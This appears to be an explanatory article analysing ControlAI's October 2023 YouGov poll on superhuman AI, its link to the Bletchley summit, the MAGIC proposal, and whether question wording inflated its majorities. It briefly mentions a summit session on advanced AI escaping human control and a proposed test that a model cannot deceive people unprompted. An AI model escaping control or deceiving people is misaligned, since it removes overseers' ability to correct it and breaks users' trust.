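# ControlAI's October 2023 YouGov poll on superhuman AI

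## ControlAI, the Bletchley summit and how the poll was done

On 18 and 19 October 2023, YouGov asked people in Britain what governments should do about artificial intelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on the most advanced AI, commissioned the survey. In its two best-known results, 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, which usually means AI that can outdo people at most intellectual tasks. ControlAI published both figures in a summary, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), on 25 October, one week before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety.

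### The summit and the dispute over scaling

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), it was the first meeting of its kind, and on the opening day the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of AI.

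The summit was about "frontier AI". GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, used this term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This includes systems already on sale, so the summit covered more than the AI that ControlAI's treaty question proposed to ban. The UK Government did include that kind of AI in the programme, scheduling a session on whether very advanced AI could escape human control.

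It also scheduled a roundtable on what developers should do to "scale responsibly". Scaling means building larger models with more computing power, which has been a main route to more capable AI. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and sets its own conditions for scaling further. By October 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ARC Evaluations, which tests AI models, had both put forward such policies.

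The government was receptive to the idea, which it called responsible capability scaling. Ministers had asked the leading companies in September to publish their safety policies, and Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) opens with responsible capability scaling. So does the list of nine recommended practices in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Officials released that document on 27 October, the day the companies published their policies. The government presented responsible scaling as a way for companies to prepare for more dangerous systems while practice in the field was still changing fast.

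ControlAI existed to oppose an international endorsement of scaling policies at the summit. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023, in the run-up to the summit, and describes the policies as a licence for AI companies to scale "without limits or guardrails". Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was paying for a few billboards in London at the time, told its supporters that ControlAI's campaign there was bigger. ControlAI later took credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, although the roundtable on scaling responsibly went ahead.

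### What ControlAI wanted instead

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) criticizes scaling policies and proposes an alternative. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil both listed ControlAI as their affiliation, Miotti also listed the AI company Conjecture, and they wrote with the summit in mind. Their first objection is about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor has to show that it is safe, but under a scaling policy, they argue, a company may carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. Nobody outside the company enforces the policy, and the company may set it aside if it believes that a competitor is taking unacceptable risks. They also distrust the tests, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and developers regularly discover what a model can do long after millions of people have started using it.

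Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in place of company policies. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that surpasses human performance. MAGIC would run the world's only AGI project, in closed facilities on an isolated network. Its staff would study how to control very powerful systems. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of arrangements through which governments could quickly halt the training of a model or withdraw one already in use. Governments would rehearse these arrangements in regular drills.

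The second proposal was a global cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody except MAGIC could go above 10^24 operations, which Miotti and Wasil put at around the size of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been on the market for almost a year, so the cap would have held companies to roughly the level of an existing product. They also wanted a lower "danger threshold", but gave no number for it. Most AI development would fall under that threshold and continue as before.

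Between the two lines, a company would have to prove to a regulator that its model would be safe before starting work, a requirement that Miotti and Wasil call "gating critical experiments". It might have to show, for example, that the model could not deceive people without being told to, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They concede that AI experts do not know how to prove such things, so the requirement would have worked much like a ban, at least at first.

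They asked a great deal of governments. Under their timetable, one major country would impose a national cap, a second summit would take up a treaty six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Scaling policies had an obvious advantage here because several companies were already putting them into practice, as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* pointed out.

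Some of the poll's answers served its sponsor by supporting these proposals. Support for a global watchdog helped the case for MAGIC, and support for a treaty against smarter-than-human AI helped the case for the cap. YouGov also asked whether companies should have to register large training runs, and Miotti and Wasil's timetable includes registration above a compute threshold as an early step. An outright ban on smarter-than-human AI goes further than the paper, which would let MAGIC build AI beyond the cap once its researchers and world leaders were convinced that it was safe. ControlAI's stake in the answers doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to look closely at who controlled which part of the poll.

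### How YouGov runs a commissioned poll

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel rather than at random from the whole population. Panel members sign up to take surveys in return for points they can exchange for small sums of money. For each survey, as YouGov's *Methodology* explains, the company works out the make-up of the population it wants to describe, then invites panel members who match it as a group. Only invited members can answer, and only once, so a campaign group cannot send its supporters to fill in the form. In its British political polling, YouGov sets quotas, or target numbers, for age and other traits.

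The people who answer a poll never match the population perfectly, so YouGov corrects for this by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. For example, if people under 25 make up 10% of adults but only 8% of those who answered, each of their answers counts 1.25 times. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, YouGov weights its UK results by age, gender, social class, region, education, vote at the last general election, vote in the EU referendum and sometimes interest in politics.

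YouGov's clients can write their own questions. The Food Standards Agency, a British government body that runs a regular survey through YouGov, drafts any new question itself and sends it to the company, where at least two experienced researchers review it. YouGov also offers free help from its questionnaire writers in an undated brochure for one of its services, the *Opinion Formers Omnibus*, and promises results within a set time after "question sign-off". So YouGov normally sees the wording and can challenge it, but the client may well have written the first draft. ControlAI did not say in its summary who wrote its questions or whether YouGov changed them.

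YouGov's *Research Services Terms & Conditions* (2019), a version four years older than the poll, requires clients to submit a draft of any press release that names YouGov as its source. Under this clause, YouGov checks how the client describes the method but not the conclusions the client draws, so phrases such as "overwhelming support" are ControlAI's own.

### What ControlAI had to disclose, and what it did

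YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies that sets transparency rules. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a published report of a poll to give the client, the dates, the interview method, the population the sample represents, the percentages, the sample size and the area covered. Where practical, the report should also give the full question wording. Within two working days, the pollster must post tables with the exact questions in the order people saw them, or supply these to anyone who asks.

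A client may keep a private poll secret. Once it publishes some of the results, the rules apply to those results and to any others on the same topics. If unpublished findings cast doubt on the published ones, the pollster has to release them too. This is the most important rule for a campaign group's poll, because the group could otherwise publish only the answers that suited it.

The British Polling Council requires disclosure, but its *Making A Complaint* explains that the Council does not police methods, cannot act on complaints about question wording, and forbids its members to present membership as a mark of quality. A reader who sees YouGov's name on a poll can therefore expect tables to exist, but cannot conclude from the name that the questions were fair.

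ControlAI gave the client, the dates and the percentages in its summary, and linked to fuller results. It did not give the sample size, which remains unknown. It also used "British voters", "the British electorate" and "the British public" interchangeably. Miotti and Wasil instead describe the poll as one of the UK electorate, which would include Northern Ireland.

YouGov probably surveyed adults across Great Britain, as it did for its own AI study in December 2023, which had a sample of 2,082. ControlAI's percentages also suggest a sample of all adults. It reported that 85% of Remain voters and 81% of Leave voters supported a global watchdog, compared with 78% of the whole sample. If everyone in the sample had voted Remain or Leave, the overall figure would be between 81% and 85%. So unless one of these numbers is a misprint, the sample must also have included many people who did not vote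 in the referendum, as a survey of all adults would. ControlAI reported a later YouGov poll more carefully, and its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the poll's dates and its sample of 2,344 adults.

### Margin of error, and the errors outside it

Even a perfectly drawn sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error expresses how large that difference is likely to be. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual formula is

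margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where the factor 1.96 sets the range so that it would catch the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. Take 60% in a sample of 2,000. The sum is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or about 0.021, so the margin is roughly plus or minus 2 points and the true figure probably lies between 58% and 62%. In a sample of 1,000 the margin would be 3 points. YouGov quotes slightly higher general figures, 2 to 2.5 points for 2,000 people and about 4 points for 1,000, and weighting does tend to widen the margin.

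The missing sample size casts little doubt on the 60% majority. YouGov typically aims for between 1,000 and 2,000 people in a survey of the general population, and anywhere in that range 60% is safely a majority. The margin of error would include an even split only if the sample had fewer than about 100 people. The sample size matters more for crossbreaks, the results for one group within the sample. If 400 of the respondents had voted Leave, a figure of 60% among them would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and small differences between parties or between Leave and Remain voters could easily be due to chance.

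The formula covers only chance error, not error from other sources such as question design. YouGov has run experiments on two common faults: questions that offer a reason for only one side, and scales that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Either can change a result without changing the margin of error.

It also leaves out the effect of who joins a panel. Weighting can correct an imbalance only in the traits that the pollster weights by. After the polls missed a Conservative majority at the 2015 general election, YouGov concluded in a review that interest in politics was the most important trait its sampling had ignored. For a poll about AI, the equivalent might be familiarity with technology, which is not on the Reuters Institute's list. People who take online surveys for points may be more at ease with computers than others of the same age, class and vote. That could make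 them calmer about AI or, if they have read more about it, more worried. It is hard to guess which way this would have moved ControlAI's figures, if at all.

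## What the poll asked and what people answered

ControlAI reported fifteen results in its summary, most of them as the share of people who supported a measure. It paraphrased the questions, so the descriptions in the table below are paraphrases too. A few phrases that Miotti and Wasil put in quotation marks are probably closer to the poll's wording: a "global watchdog", preventing AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities", and an "incredibly powerful and dangerous technology".

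YouGov surveyed 2,086 people online and weighted the answers to represent all UK adults. The summary leaves out the sample size, which appears in ControlAI's *Poll Results*, a later page for its campaign against deepfakes.

| Measure or opinion (ControlAI's paraphrase) | Support | Oppose | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How capable AI should become** | | | |
| Prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not given | 26% |
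| Outright prevent superhuman AI, not just delay it | 60% | not given | 40% |
| International treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | not given | 40% |
| Slow down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| **Supervision** | | | |
| Global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Companies must register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Regulate the creation of models, not only their deployment | 71% | 9% | 20% |
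| Government power to prohibit the release of models | 70% | not given | 30% |
| Government able to regulate today's most advanced AI | 69% | not given | 31% |
| Limits on AI models that we don't currently understand | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| **Harm** | | | |
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Technology companies liable for harms from their technology | 79% | not given | 21% |
| **General attitudes** | | | |
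| Policy should treat AI as a dangerous and powerful technology | 72% | not given | 28% |
| AI is an important issue for public policy | 66% | not given | 34% |

ControlAI gave "don't know" figures only for registering training runs (18%) and regulating model creation (20%). The other numbers in the last column come from subtraction, so they include people who were opposed wherever ControlAI gave no figure for opposition.

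That gap matters most for the two best-known results, the treaty and preventing a rapid rise, for which ControlAI published only the support. It published the opposition to six other measures, which was between 5% and 11% for five of them and 24% for slowing AI down. The 40% who did not back the treaty could be mostly undecided or mostly opposed. If about 20% answered "don't know", as on the technical questions, then about 20% opposed the treaty, making it nearly as contentious as slowing AI down. This is a rough guess, but it is more likely than opposition as low as the 8% against a watchdog.

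### Slowing AI down, preventing a rapid rise, and banning superhuman AI

Slowing AI down means it keeps improving, but more slowly. Preventing AI from rapidly becoming superhuman rules out a sudden jump but allows AI to reach that level gradually. Preventing superhuman AI outright means AI never reaches that level. Someone who would accept superhuman AI in 2070, after decades of testing, but not in 2027, could agree that policy should prevent a rapid rise and still reject a ban.

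People who retold the results often left out the word "rapidly". Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told its supporters that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and Miotti and Wasil also omitted the word. Without it, the result seems to be about limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it gets there, and ControlAI's own figure for such a limit was 14 points lower. The original question probably mentioned speed. A similar American question, listed in PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, was about preventing AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", and the last three words match Miotti and Wasil's quotation.

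In Britain, 57% preferred slowing down the development of AI. Miotti and Wasil give the figure as 82% in their opening summary, which mixes British and American polls, but the 82% is from the United States.

In the poll, 74% wanted to prevent a rapid rise to superhuman AI, and 57% wanted AI to slow down. At least 17% of the sample (74 minus 57) must therefore have supported the first policy without supporting a slowdown. Anyone who thought in October 2023 that AI was still far from superhuman could reasonably have seen no danger in the existing pace, but wanted the government to step in if progress suddenly sped up. Others may have hesitated to support a slowdown because, unlike a limit on superhuman AI, it also affects AI that people already use or hope to benefit from, such as tools for medical diagnosis.

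*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported on a poll of 2,003 UK adults that the research company Public First ran in March 2023. Only 20% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 42% wanted the government to spend more on such research. Seven months later, 60% of ControlAI's sample supported a treaty against smarter-than-human AI. Opinion may have changed in between, but it is more likely that many people like AI in general and dislike the idea of AI that is smarter than they are.

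The same attitude would explain why prevention, at 60%, had at least as much support as slowing down. A permanent ceiling is much stricter than a slowdown, so it should have had less support if people were judging strictness. Unless the wording accounts for the difference, people seem to have reacted mainly to whether a question was about superhuman AI or AI in general.

It is hard to know how respondents pictured superhuman AI, because ControlAI does not say whether the questions explained "superhuman" or "smarter-than-human", and people had very different ideas of what AI could already do. In the Public First survey, 21% believed that somebody had already developed human-level artificial general intelligence, and 27% chose a human adult when asked which animal came closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI. People with such views might have understood a ban on smarter-than-human AI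 as stopping roughly at the current level, while others might have imagined a machine from a film.

### One 60% or two?

ControlAI reports 60% support for an international treaty and, in a later paragraph, 60% support for the view that policy should "not just delay but outright prevent" superhuman AI. These look like two questions, since a person can want policy to prevent superhuman AI but doubt that other countries would keep to a treaty.

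ControlAI never presents the two results side by side, gives no opposition figure for either, and uses "superintelligent", "superhuman" and "smarter-than-human" interchangeably. A single question described in two ways would fit its summary almost as well as two separate questions. Nothing ControlAI wrote about the results settles which it was, so it is safer not to treat the two figures as confirming each other.

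### Supervision, deepfakes and trust

Far fewer respondents opposed supervising AI than opposed slowing it down. Supporters of a global watchdog outnumbered opponents by almost ten to one. Most respondents (74%) thought that companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce new models from data. Nearly as many (71%) supported regulating how companies create models as well as how they release them for use.

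ControlAI stressed that most people supported these rules instead of choosing "don't know", even though the questions were technical. It is less clear that they had views on training runs specifically. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, which came out in the week of the summit, about half of Britons said they had little or no understanding of AI and the issues around it. Yet 82% of ControlAI's sample took a side on registration. Many were probably expressing a general wish for somebody to monitor AI companies. That is a real attitude that a government could act on, but it gives little guidance on which training runs companies should register or with whom.

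The poll also found that 69% wanted limits on AI models that we don't currently understand. ControlAI pointed out that many current models are hard for even AI scientists to understand, so the limits could cover a lot of products already on sale. About a third of UK adults had used ChatGPT by March 2023, according to Dupont and colleagues. Some of them may have supported the limits without realising that they could apply to a product they used.

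People can also want the government to have powers without trusting it to use them well. In ControlAI's sample, 70% thought the government should be able to prohibit the release of an AI model. In YouGov's own survey, only 14% of Britons were confident that current and future UK governments could regulate AI effectively. Confidence was low among both Conservative voters (17%) and Labour voters (13%).

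The largest majority in the poll, 86%, supported a ban on non-consensual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people made without their permission. ControlAI's list of main results describes this only as "a ban on deep-fakes". When ControlAI commissioned polls in other countries that November, support for a ban on non-consensual deepfakes was lower than in Britain, at 82% in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy. The other question about harm was much broader, and 79% agreed that technology companies should be liable for harm their technology causes.

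ControlAI misstated its result on trust. It wrote that only 12% had "much or little trust" in technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. This cannot be right, because ControlAI's next sentence reports that around 80% of each main party's voters had little or no trust in them. The 12% must be the people who had at least a fair amount of trust in the executives. ControlAI's later page on deepfakes supports this reading, although it describes the 12% as trusting AI companies rather than technology chief executives. A different question in YouGov's survey in the week of the summit produced a similar number, with 18% thinking that the companies developing AI would do so responsibly.

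### Party and referendum vote

ControlAI concluded that opinion on AI was not polarised by party. The breakdowns it published mostly support this. Support for preventing a rapid rise to superhuman AI was above 70% among Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, and among both Remain and Leave voters. A majority of each party's voters also supported the treaty. The share with low trust in technology executives was 78% among Conservative voters, 81% among Labour voters and 83% among Liberal Democrat voters, and differences that small could be due to chance.

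Labour and Conservative voters differed more clearly on whether AI mattered as an issue for public policy. Large majorities of both thought it did, but the share was 73% among Labour voters and 63% among Conservatives. With several hundred people in each group, a 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Support for a global watchdog was 4 points higher among Remain voters than Leave voters, as one might expect from people who voted to stay in the EU, though that gap is about as large as chance alone could produce. More surprisingly, the treaty had more support among Leave voters (69%) than Remain voters (60%). Perhaps respondents saw a watchdog as a new international authority but a treaty as a simple ban.

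The treaty figures also look odd beside the overall result. Support was 60% among Remain voters and higher among Leave voters, yet it was only 60% in the whole sample. For that to be true, support among everyone else must have been well below 60%. Suppose that Remain and Leave voters each made up 37.5% of the sample, which leaves 25% for people who did not vote, were too young in 2016 or could not say how they had voted. If x is the support among this last group, then

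0.375 × 60 + 0.375 × 69 + 0.25 × x = 60

and x comes to about 46%.

The assumed shares are realistic. In a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,745 adults in Great Britain from 21 to 23 October, days after ControlAI's poll, 39% of respondents were Remain voters and 37% were Leave voters before weighting. With these shares, x is again about 46%. But ControlAI rounded its percentages, and because the last group is small, rounding alone could put the true value of x anywhere from about 42% to 50%.

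The drop to 46% is plausible, because the same calculation for the watchdog shows a similar gap. It gives 62% among everyone else, compared with an average of about 83% among Remain and Leave voters, so this group was some 20 points less supportive on both questions. People who don't vote in referendums may well be less likely to have a firm opinion on AI policy too, and if many of them answered "don't know", that could explain the treaty figures. A misprint is still possible, since ControlAI's summary does contain slips. Apart from the sentence about trust, it dates the 2016 referendum to 2017.

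### Extinction

The British poll results that Miotti and Wasil list in the appendix to their paper on extinction risk concern how AI should be handled, rather than fear of human extinction. They show 78% support for a watchdog, 74% for preventing superhuman capabilities and 72% for treating AI as powerful and dangerous. The paper's opening summary also says that 83% believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but that figure, like the 82% for slowing down, comes from American polling.

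ControlAI's summary has no figure for extinction either. YouGov may have asked about it without ControlAI reporting the answer, but a group campaigning on extinction risk would have had reason to publish a high number, and Miotti and Wasil's paper was the obvious place for it. The results ControlAI published measure support for policies. People can want to prevent superhuman AI without expecting extinction, because they fear for their jobs or don't want a few companies to have that much power.

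The nearest British evidence on extinction is the Public First survey of March 2023. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, summarises its findings as a 9% chance of extinction from AI, with about 50% of people worried. That 9% is an average, and it describes few of the respondents. Dupont and colleagues report that, among those who gave an opinion, around half put the chance of extinction within a hundred years below 1%, while 27% put it at 10% or more. The typical answer was therefore about 1%, and if the 27% gave an average answer of about 30%, they would account for nearly all of the 9% average.

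The figure for worry came from a separate question about dangers over the next fifty years, in which 49% were worried about AI and 46% were not. Far more people were worried about a major international war (83%), nuclear war (79%) and climate change (77%). When asked which of these dangers carried a real risk of a breakdown in human civilisation, 20% chose AI, the lowest share for any of them. Among those who thought extinction highly unlikely, only 12% doubted that anyone would develop advanced AI within a hundred years, and 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first.

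During the summit, too, only 18% of Britons told YouGov that they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Those who think first of jobs may still worry about survival if a pollster raises it. In December 2025, when YouGov asked directly about a threat to humanity from AI, 75% of Britons said they were concerned.

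## Whether the wording produced the majorities

ControlAI already wanted strict limits on AI when it commissioned the poll, and YouGov's respondents endorsed those limits. A sceptic could argue that the questionnaire made this almost inevitable. As far as the published wording shows, YouGov did not tell respondents about the limits' possible drawbacks or why anyone might oppose them, and most respondents had probably given the subject little thought. On this view, the majorities are largely a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by how a pollster words or introduces a question.

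Nobody seems to have published a criticism that specifically accuses the October 2023 poll of producing its majorities through wording. The closest is an article on BGR, a technology news site, about ControlAI's 2025 poll, but its writer objected to banning AI, not to YouGov's wording. Critics have made the general complaint about other surveys. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of "leading questions and false choices" in a survey on AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that used public surveys on AI and concluded that such surveys are prone to carry their designers' assumptions and that researchers report their methods unevenly.

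### Where the questions probably came from

ControlAI published only fragments of the British questions, as did Miotti and Wasil. PauseAI lists fuller texts of two very similar American questions from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for safeguards against catastrophic risks from AI. AIPI asked Americans about "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence (AI)", which 49% supported and 20% opposed. It also asked about "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", where the split was 70% to 14%.

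ControlAI probably reused these questions with small changes. Besides the shared words "reaching superhuman capabilities", its summary puts "smarter-than-human" in quotation marks, as AIPI's question does. Miotti and Wasil also cite AIPI's polling in their paper. Both groups also asked about liability. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, YouGov asked American voters in early September 2023 whether AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology, and 73% said yes and 11% no. ControlAI's figure six weeks later was 79%. But ControlAI never said it had borrowed anything, and PauseAI gives no date for the treaty question, so it is uncertain which of the two groups asked it first.

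If the questions were nearly the same, the American results can't show whether the wording was fair, because both polls would share any bias. AIPI wasn't neutral either, and said its role was to "gauge and shape public opinion". But the results show that this wording doesn't guarantee a majority, since support for the treaty fell just short of one in the United States. They also suggest how much opposition ControlAI left out of its summary. The 20% of Americans who opposed the treaty match the rough estimate for Britain in the previous section.

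### Agreeing out of habit

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. ControlAI wrote that people "agreed" with preventing a rapid rise to superhuman AI and with registering training runs. YouGov may therefore have asked them to agree or disagree with statements, but ControlAI's paraphrase is weak evidence for that.

One way to measure the bias is to ask the same question in reverse. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which covers the Sentience Institute's 2023 polling of Americans, describes such a test. When asked about support for government regulation that slows AI development, 71% supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people must have been willing to agree with either version. Without them, support was at most 63% and opposition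 at most 29%. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one, a narrower margin than the 71% alone had suggested.

British respondents show signs of the same habit. In the 2024 edition of their survey for Public First, Dupont and colleagues found majorities for introducing each of ten AI policies immediately, yet 56% agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new laws and regulations. A careful person could hold both views, but respondents may also have agreed with each statement because it sounded sensible.

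Some survey statements give people almost nothing to disagree with. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported overwhelming agreement that AI needs careful management, with 91% of American respondents agreeing and 3% disagreeing. Similarly, hardly anyone had a reason to say no when ControlAI asked whether AI was an important issue for public policy, and saying yes didn't commit them to supporting a particular law.

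Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes, probably added several points to ControlAI's figures, but it can't explain why some proposals did so much better than others. Three times as many respondents opposed slowing AI down (24%) as opposed a global watchdog (8%), and acquiescence should have helped both proposals about equally. Another advocacy group's poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also found little support for one proposal, with only 16% of respondents saying they would override state AI laws.

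### "Dangerous", "watchdog" and "smarter-than-human"

The most obviously loaded phrase in the poll is "incredibly powerful and dangerous technology". Someone who thought AI was powerful but fairly safe had to accept or reject the whole description. The 72% who wanted policy to treat AI this way may well include people who mainly agreed that it is powerful.

"Watchdog" is milder, but it suggests a body that protects the public, which few people would oppose. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues used drier language, asking about an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security. 68% wanted one now, compared with 78% for ControlAI's watchdog. Their respondents could also say that a policy might be needed later but not yet, which must have drawn some people away. So the word "watchdog" probably added less than 10 points.

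Descriptions of AI can have larger effects. In January 2023 Monmouth University, an American pollster, described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm from it. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities thought the description might have made people think of frightening machines. But it had also offered a finer scale of answers, which made it easier to lean slightly towards good or harm.

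The same two pollsters found levels of support 15 points apart on a question they worded very similarly, so wording can't be assumed to explain every gap between polls. Both asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth, which polled by telephone, found 55% in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities, which used an online pool, found 70% in favour and 21% against.

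People may also disagree about what "smarter-than-human" means. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) cautions that even the term "AI" covers many technologies and is often poorly understood. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a repeat of an earlier American poll with 500 people. Follow-up interviews about their answers showed that respondents had different things in mind when they judged "AI". The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms in its survey undefined, and 24% of Americans surveyed said that artificial superintelligence already existed.

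YouGov's own survey of December 2023 used plainer questions, which YouGov wrote itself. It asked people in Britain how comfortable they would be with AI at three levels of intelligence. The share who were uncomfortable was 38% for AI less intelligent than the average person, 50% for AI as intelligent as a human, and 60% for AI more intelligent than the average human. At the highest level, 26% were comfortable. People were evidently responding to the idea of greater intelligence, even without a campaign group's wording.

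The share of people uncomfortable with AI that is cleverer than most people, 60%, is easy to over-read because it equals ControlAI's figure for the treaty. Many people are uncomfortable with things they would not ban. More than a third of the sample was uncomfortable even with the least intelligent kind of AI, and discomfort was only about 22 points higher for AI that is cleverer than most people. The survey supports ControlAI's claim that Britons dislike the prospect of such AI, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a treaty.

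### Question order and one-sided information

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. If YouGov asked about deepfakes and "dangerous" technology before it asked about the treaty, people would have reached the treaty question already thinking about harm. ControlAI did not give the question order in its summary, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Polls in which people read an argument just before answering give a rough guide to the effect of wording. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and American pollsters tested several versions of the idea. The figures below come from AI Impacts' list *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) and from Rethink Priorities.

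| Version of the pause question, 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, later versions, one with a short opposing statement | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April, with both sides' views | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov for AIPI, July, "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Support was 20 points lower for the last version in the table than for the first, and only the last version fell short of a majority. Its supporters still outnumbered its opponents by about two to one. The last version also proposed something stricter, so wording alone doesn't explain the drop.

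Rethink Priorities tried to make its question more neutral. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than a thousand, and it added the view of leaders who disagreed. Support was 7 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's later versions. The opposing view may not have been the main reason, because support was still 60%, with 21% against, in YouGov's version with an opposing statement. Rethink Priorities also recorded 20% as neutral, and some of these people might have chosen mild support if pressed.

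### Costs and middle answers

The choice of answers made a bigger difference than any single word. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 82% of 1,001 American voters chose going "slowly and deliberately" with AI, and 8% chose speeding up. When the same voters were given the statement that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, 62% agreed and 26% disagreed. Voters content with the existing pace could disagree with that statement, but neither option in the first question clearly fit their view.

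ControlAI's result on slowing down, 57% to 24%, looks much more like the second. In this respect, its question seems fairer than the one that produced the 82% Miotti and Wasil quoted.

Polls that added a middle option did not find a majority for slowing down. In the United States in March 2023, Public First asked people whether AI development should accelerate, slow down or continue at about the same pace. Only 33% wanted to slow down, while 39% preferred the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. When Dupont and colleagues offered UK adults the same three choices about advanced AI in 2024, more than a third chose slowing down and more than a third chose the current pace. Many people who say yes to a slowdown apparently have no strong objection to the current pace.

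Dupont and colleagues also asked a question that mentioned a possible downside of slowing AI development. One option was that the UK should seek to stay at the technological frontier and develop AI rapidly, so as to have the world's most powerful systems. The other was that it should develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries such as China take the lead. The public split almost evenly, with 43% for responsible development and 39% for staying at the frontier.

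This is a hard test, perhaps too hard. The question gave a serious drawback for the responsible option but only a benefit for the frontier option, with no mention of accidents or misuse. A neutral question would have given a drawback for both. In the question, other countries also carry on when Britain slows down, which an international treaty is supposed to prevent. The result is therefore stronger evidence against public support for a slowdown by Britain alone than against support for ControlAI's treaty. A reasonable reply might be that China would never sign the treaty or would cheat, but then the poll would have had to ask what people want if the treaty fails.

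Conditions can also increase support. In the same survey, people were fairly evenly divided on letting AI diagnose patients, but 73% supported it if a human doctor checked the result. Respondents might likewise accept smarter-than-human AI under strict enough safeguards. Miotti and Wasil's plan allows for such AI through MAGIC, their proposed international project. ControlAI reported no question that offered this alternative to a ban.

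### What the "don't know" answers show

ControlAI stressed how few people answered "don't know" to its technical questions, 18% on registering training runs and 20% on regulating model creation.

This would be strong evidence of real opinions if people reliably chose "don't know" whenever a question was beyond them. A week later, YouGov (2023) asked 2,805 adults in Britain how much confidence they had in UK governments to regulate AI, and apparently 14% answered "don't know". People can answer that question from their general view of politicians. A question about registering large training runs is much harder, but the share answering "don't know" was only 4 points higher.

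Few people can have had a settled view on the subject. Even in 2024, only 31% of UK adults surveyed by Dupont and colleagues were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, and 40% had been unaware that leading companies were trying to create superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Many of ControlAI's respondents were probably considering a ban on such AI for the first time. Rethink Priorities raised this concern about its own poll, warning of "pseudo-opinions", answers that people give because they were asked.

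People who have never heard of a proposal can still judge it by what they already believe about technology companies, governments and risk, and they would tend to give the same answer if asked again. ControlAI's 2025 poll got 73% and 60% on questions close to the 2023 poll's two best-known ones, which pure guesswork would not produce. Such answers can't show how firmly people would hold to them after hearing the other side.

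Some of the support for registering training runs could have come from people who had no view on it. If half of ControlAI's sample had no view, including all 18% who answered "don't know", then 32% of the sample answered yes or no without having a view. If all of them said yes, genuine support falls from 74% to 42%, against 8% opposed. Under this deliberately harsh assumption, supporters are no longer a majority, but they still outnumber opponents by about five to one.

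### How many points wording could move

Together, the comparisons suggest that a more neutral wording would typically have lowered support by 5 to 10 points. A one-sided introduction or a missing middle answer can make a difference of about 20 points, and sometimes much more. These figures are rough, partly because most of the experiments were American and partly because pollsters can get different results from the same question.

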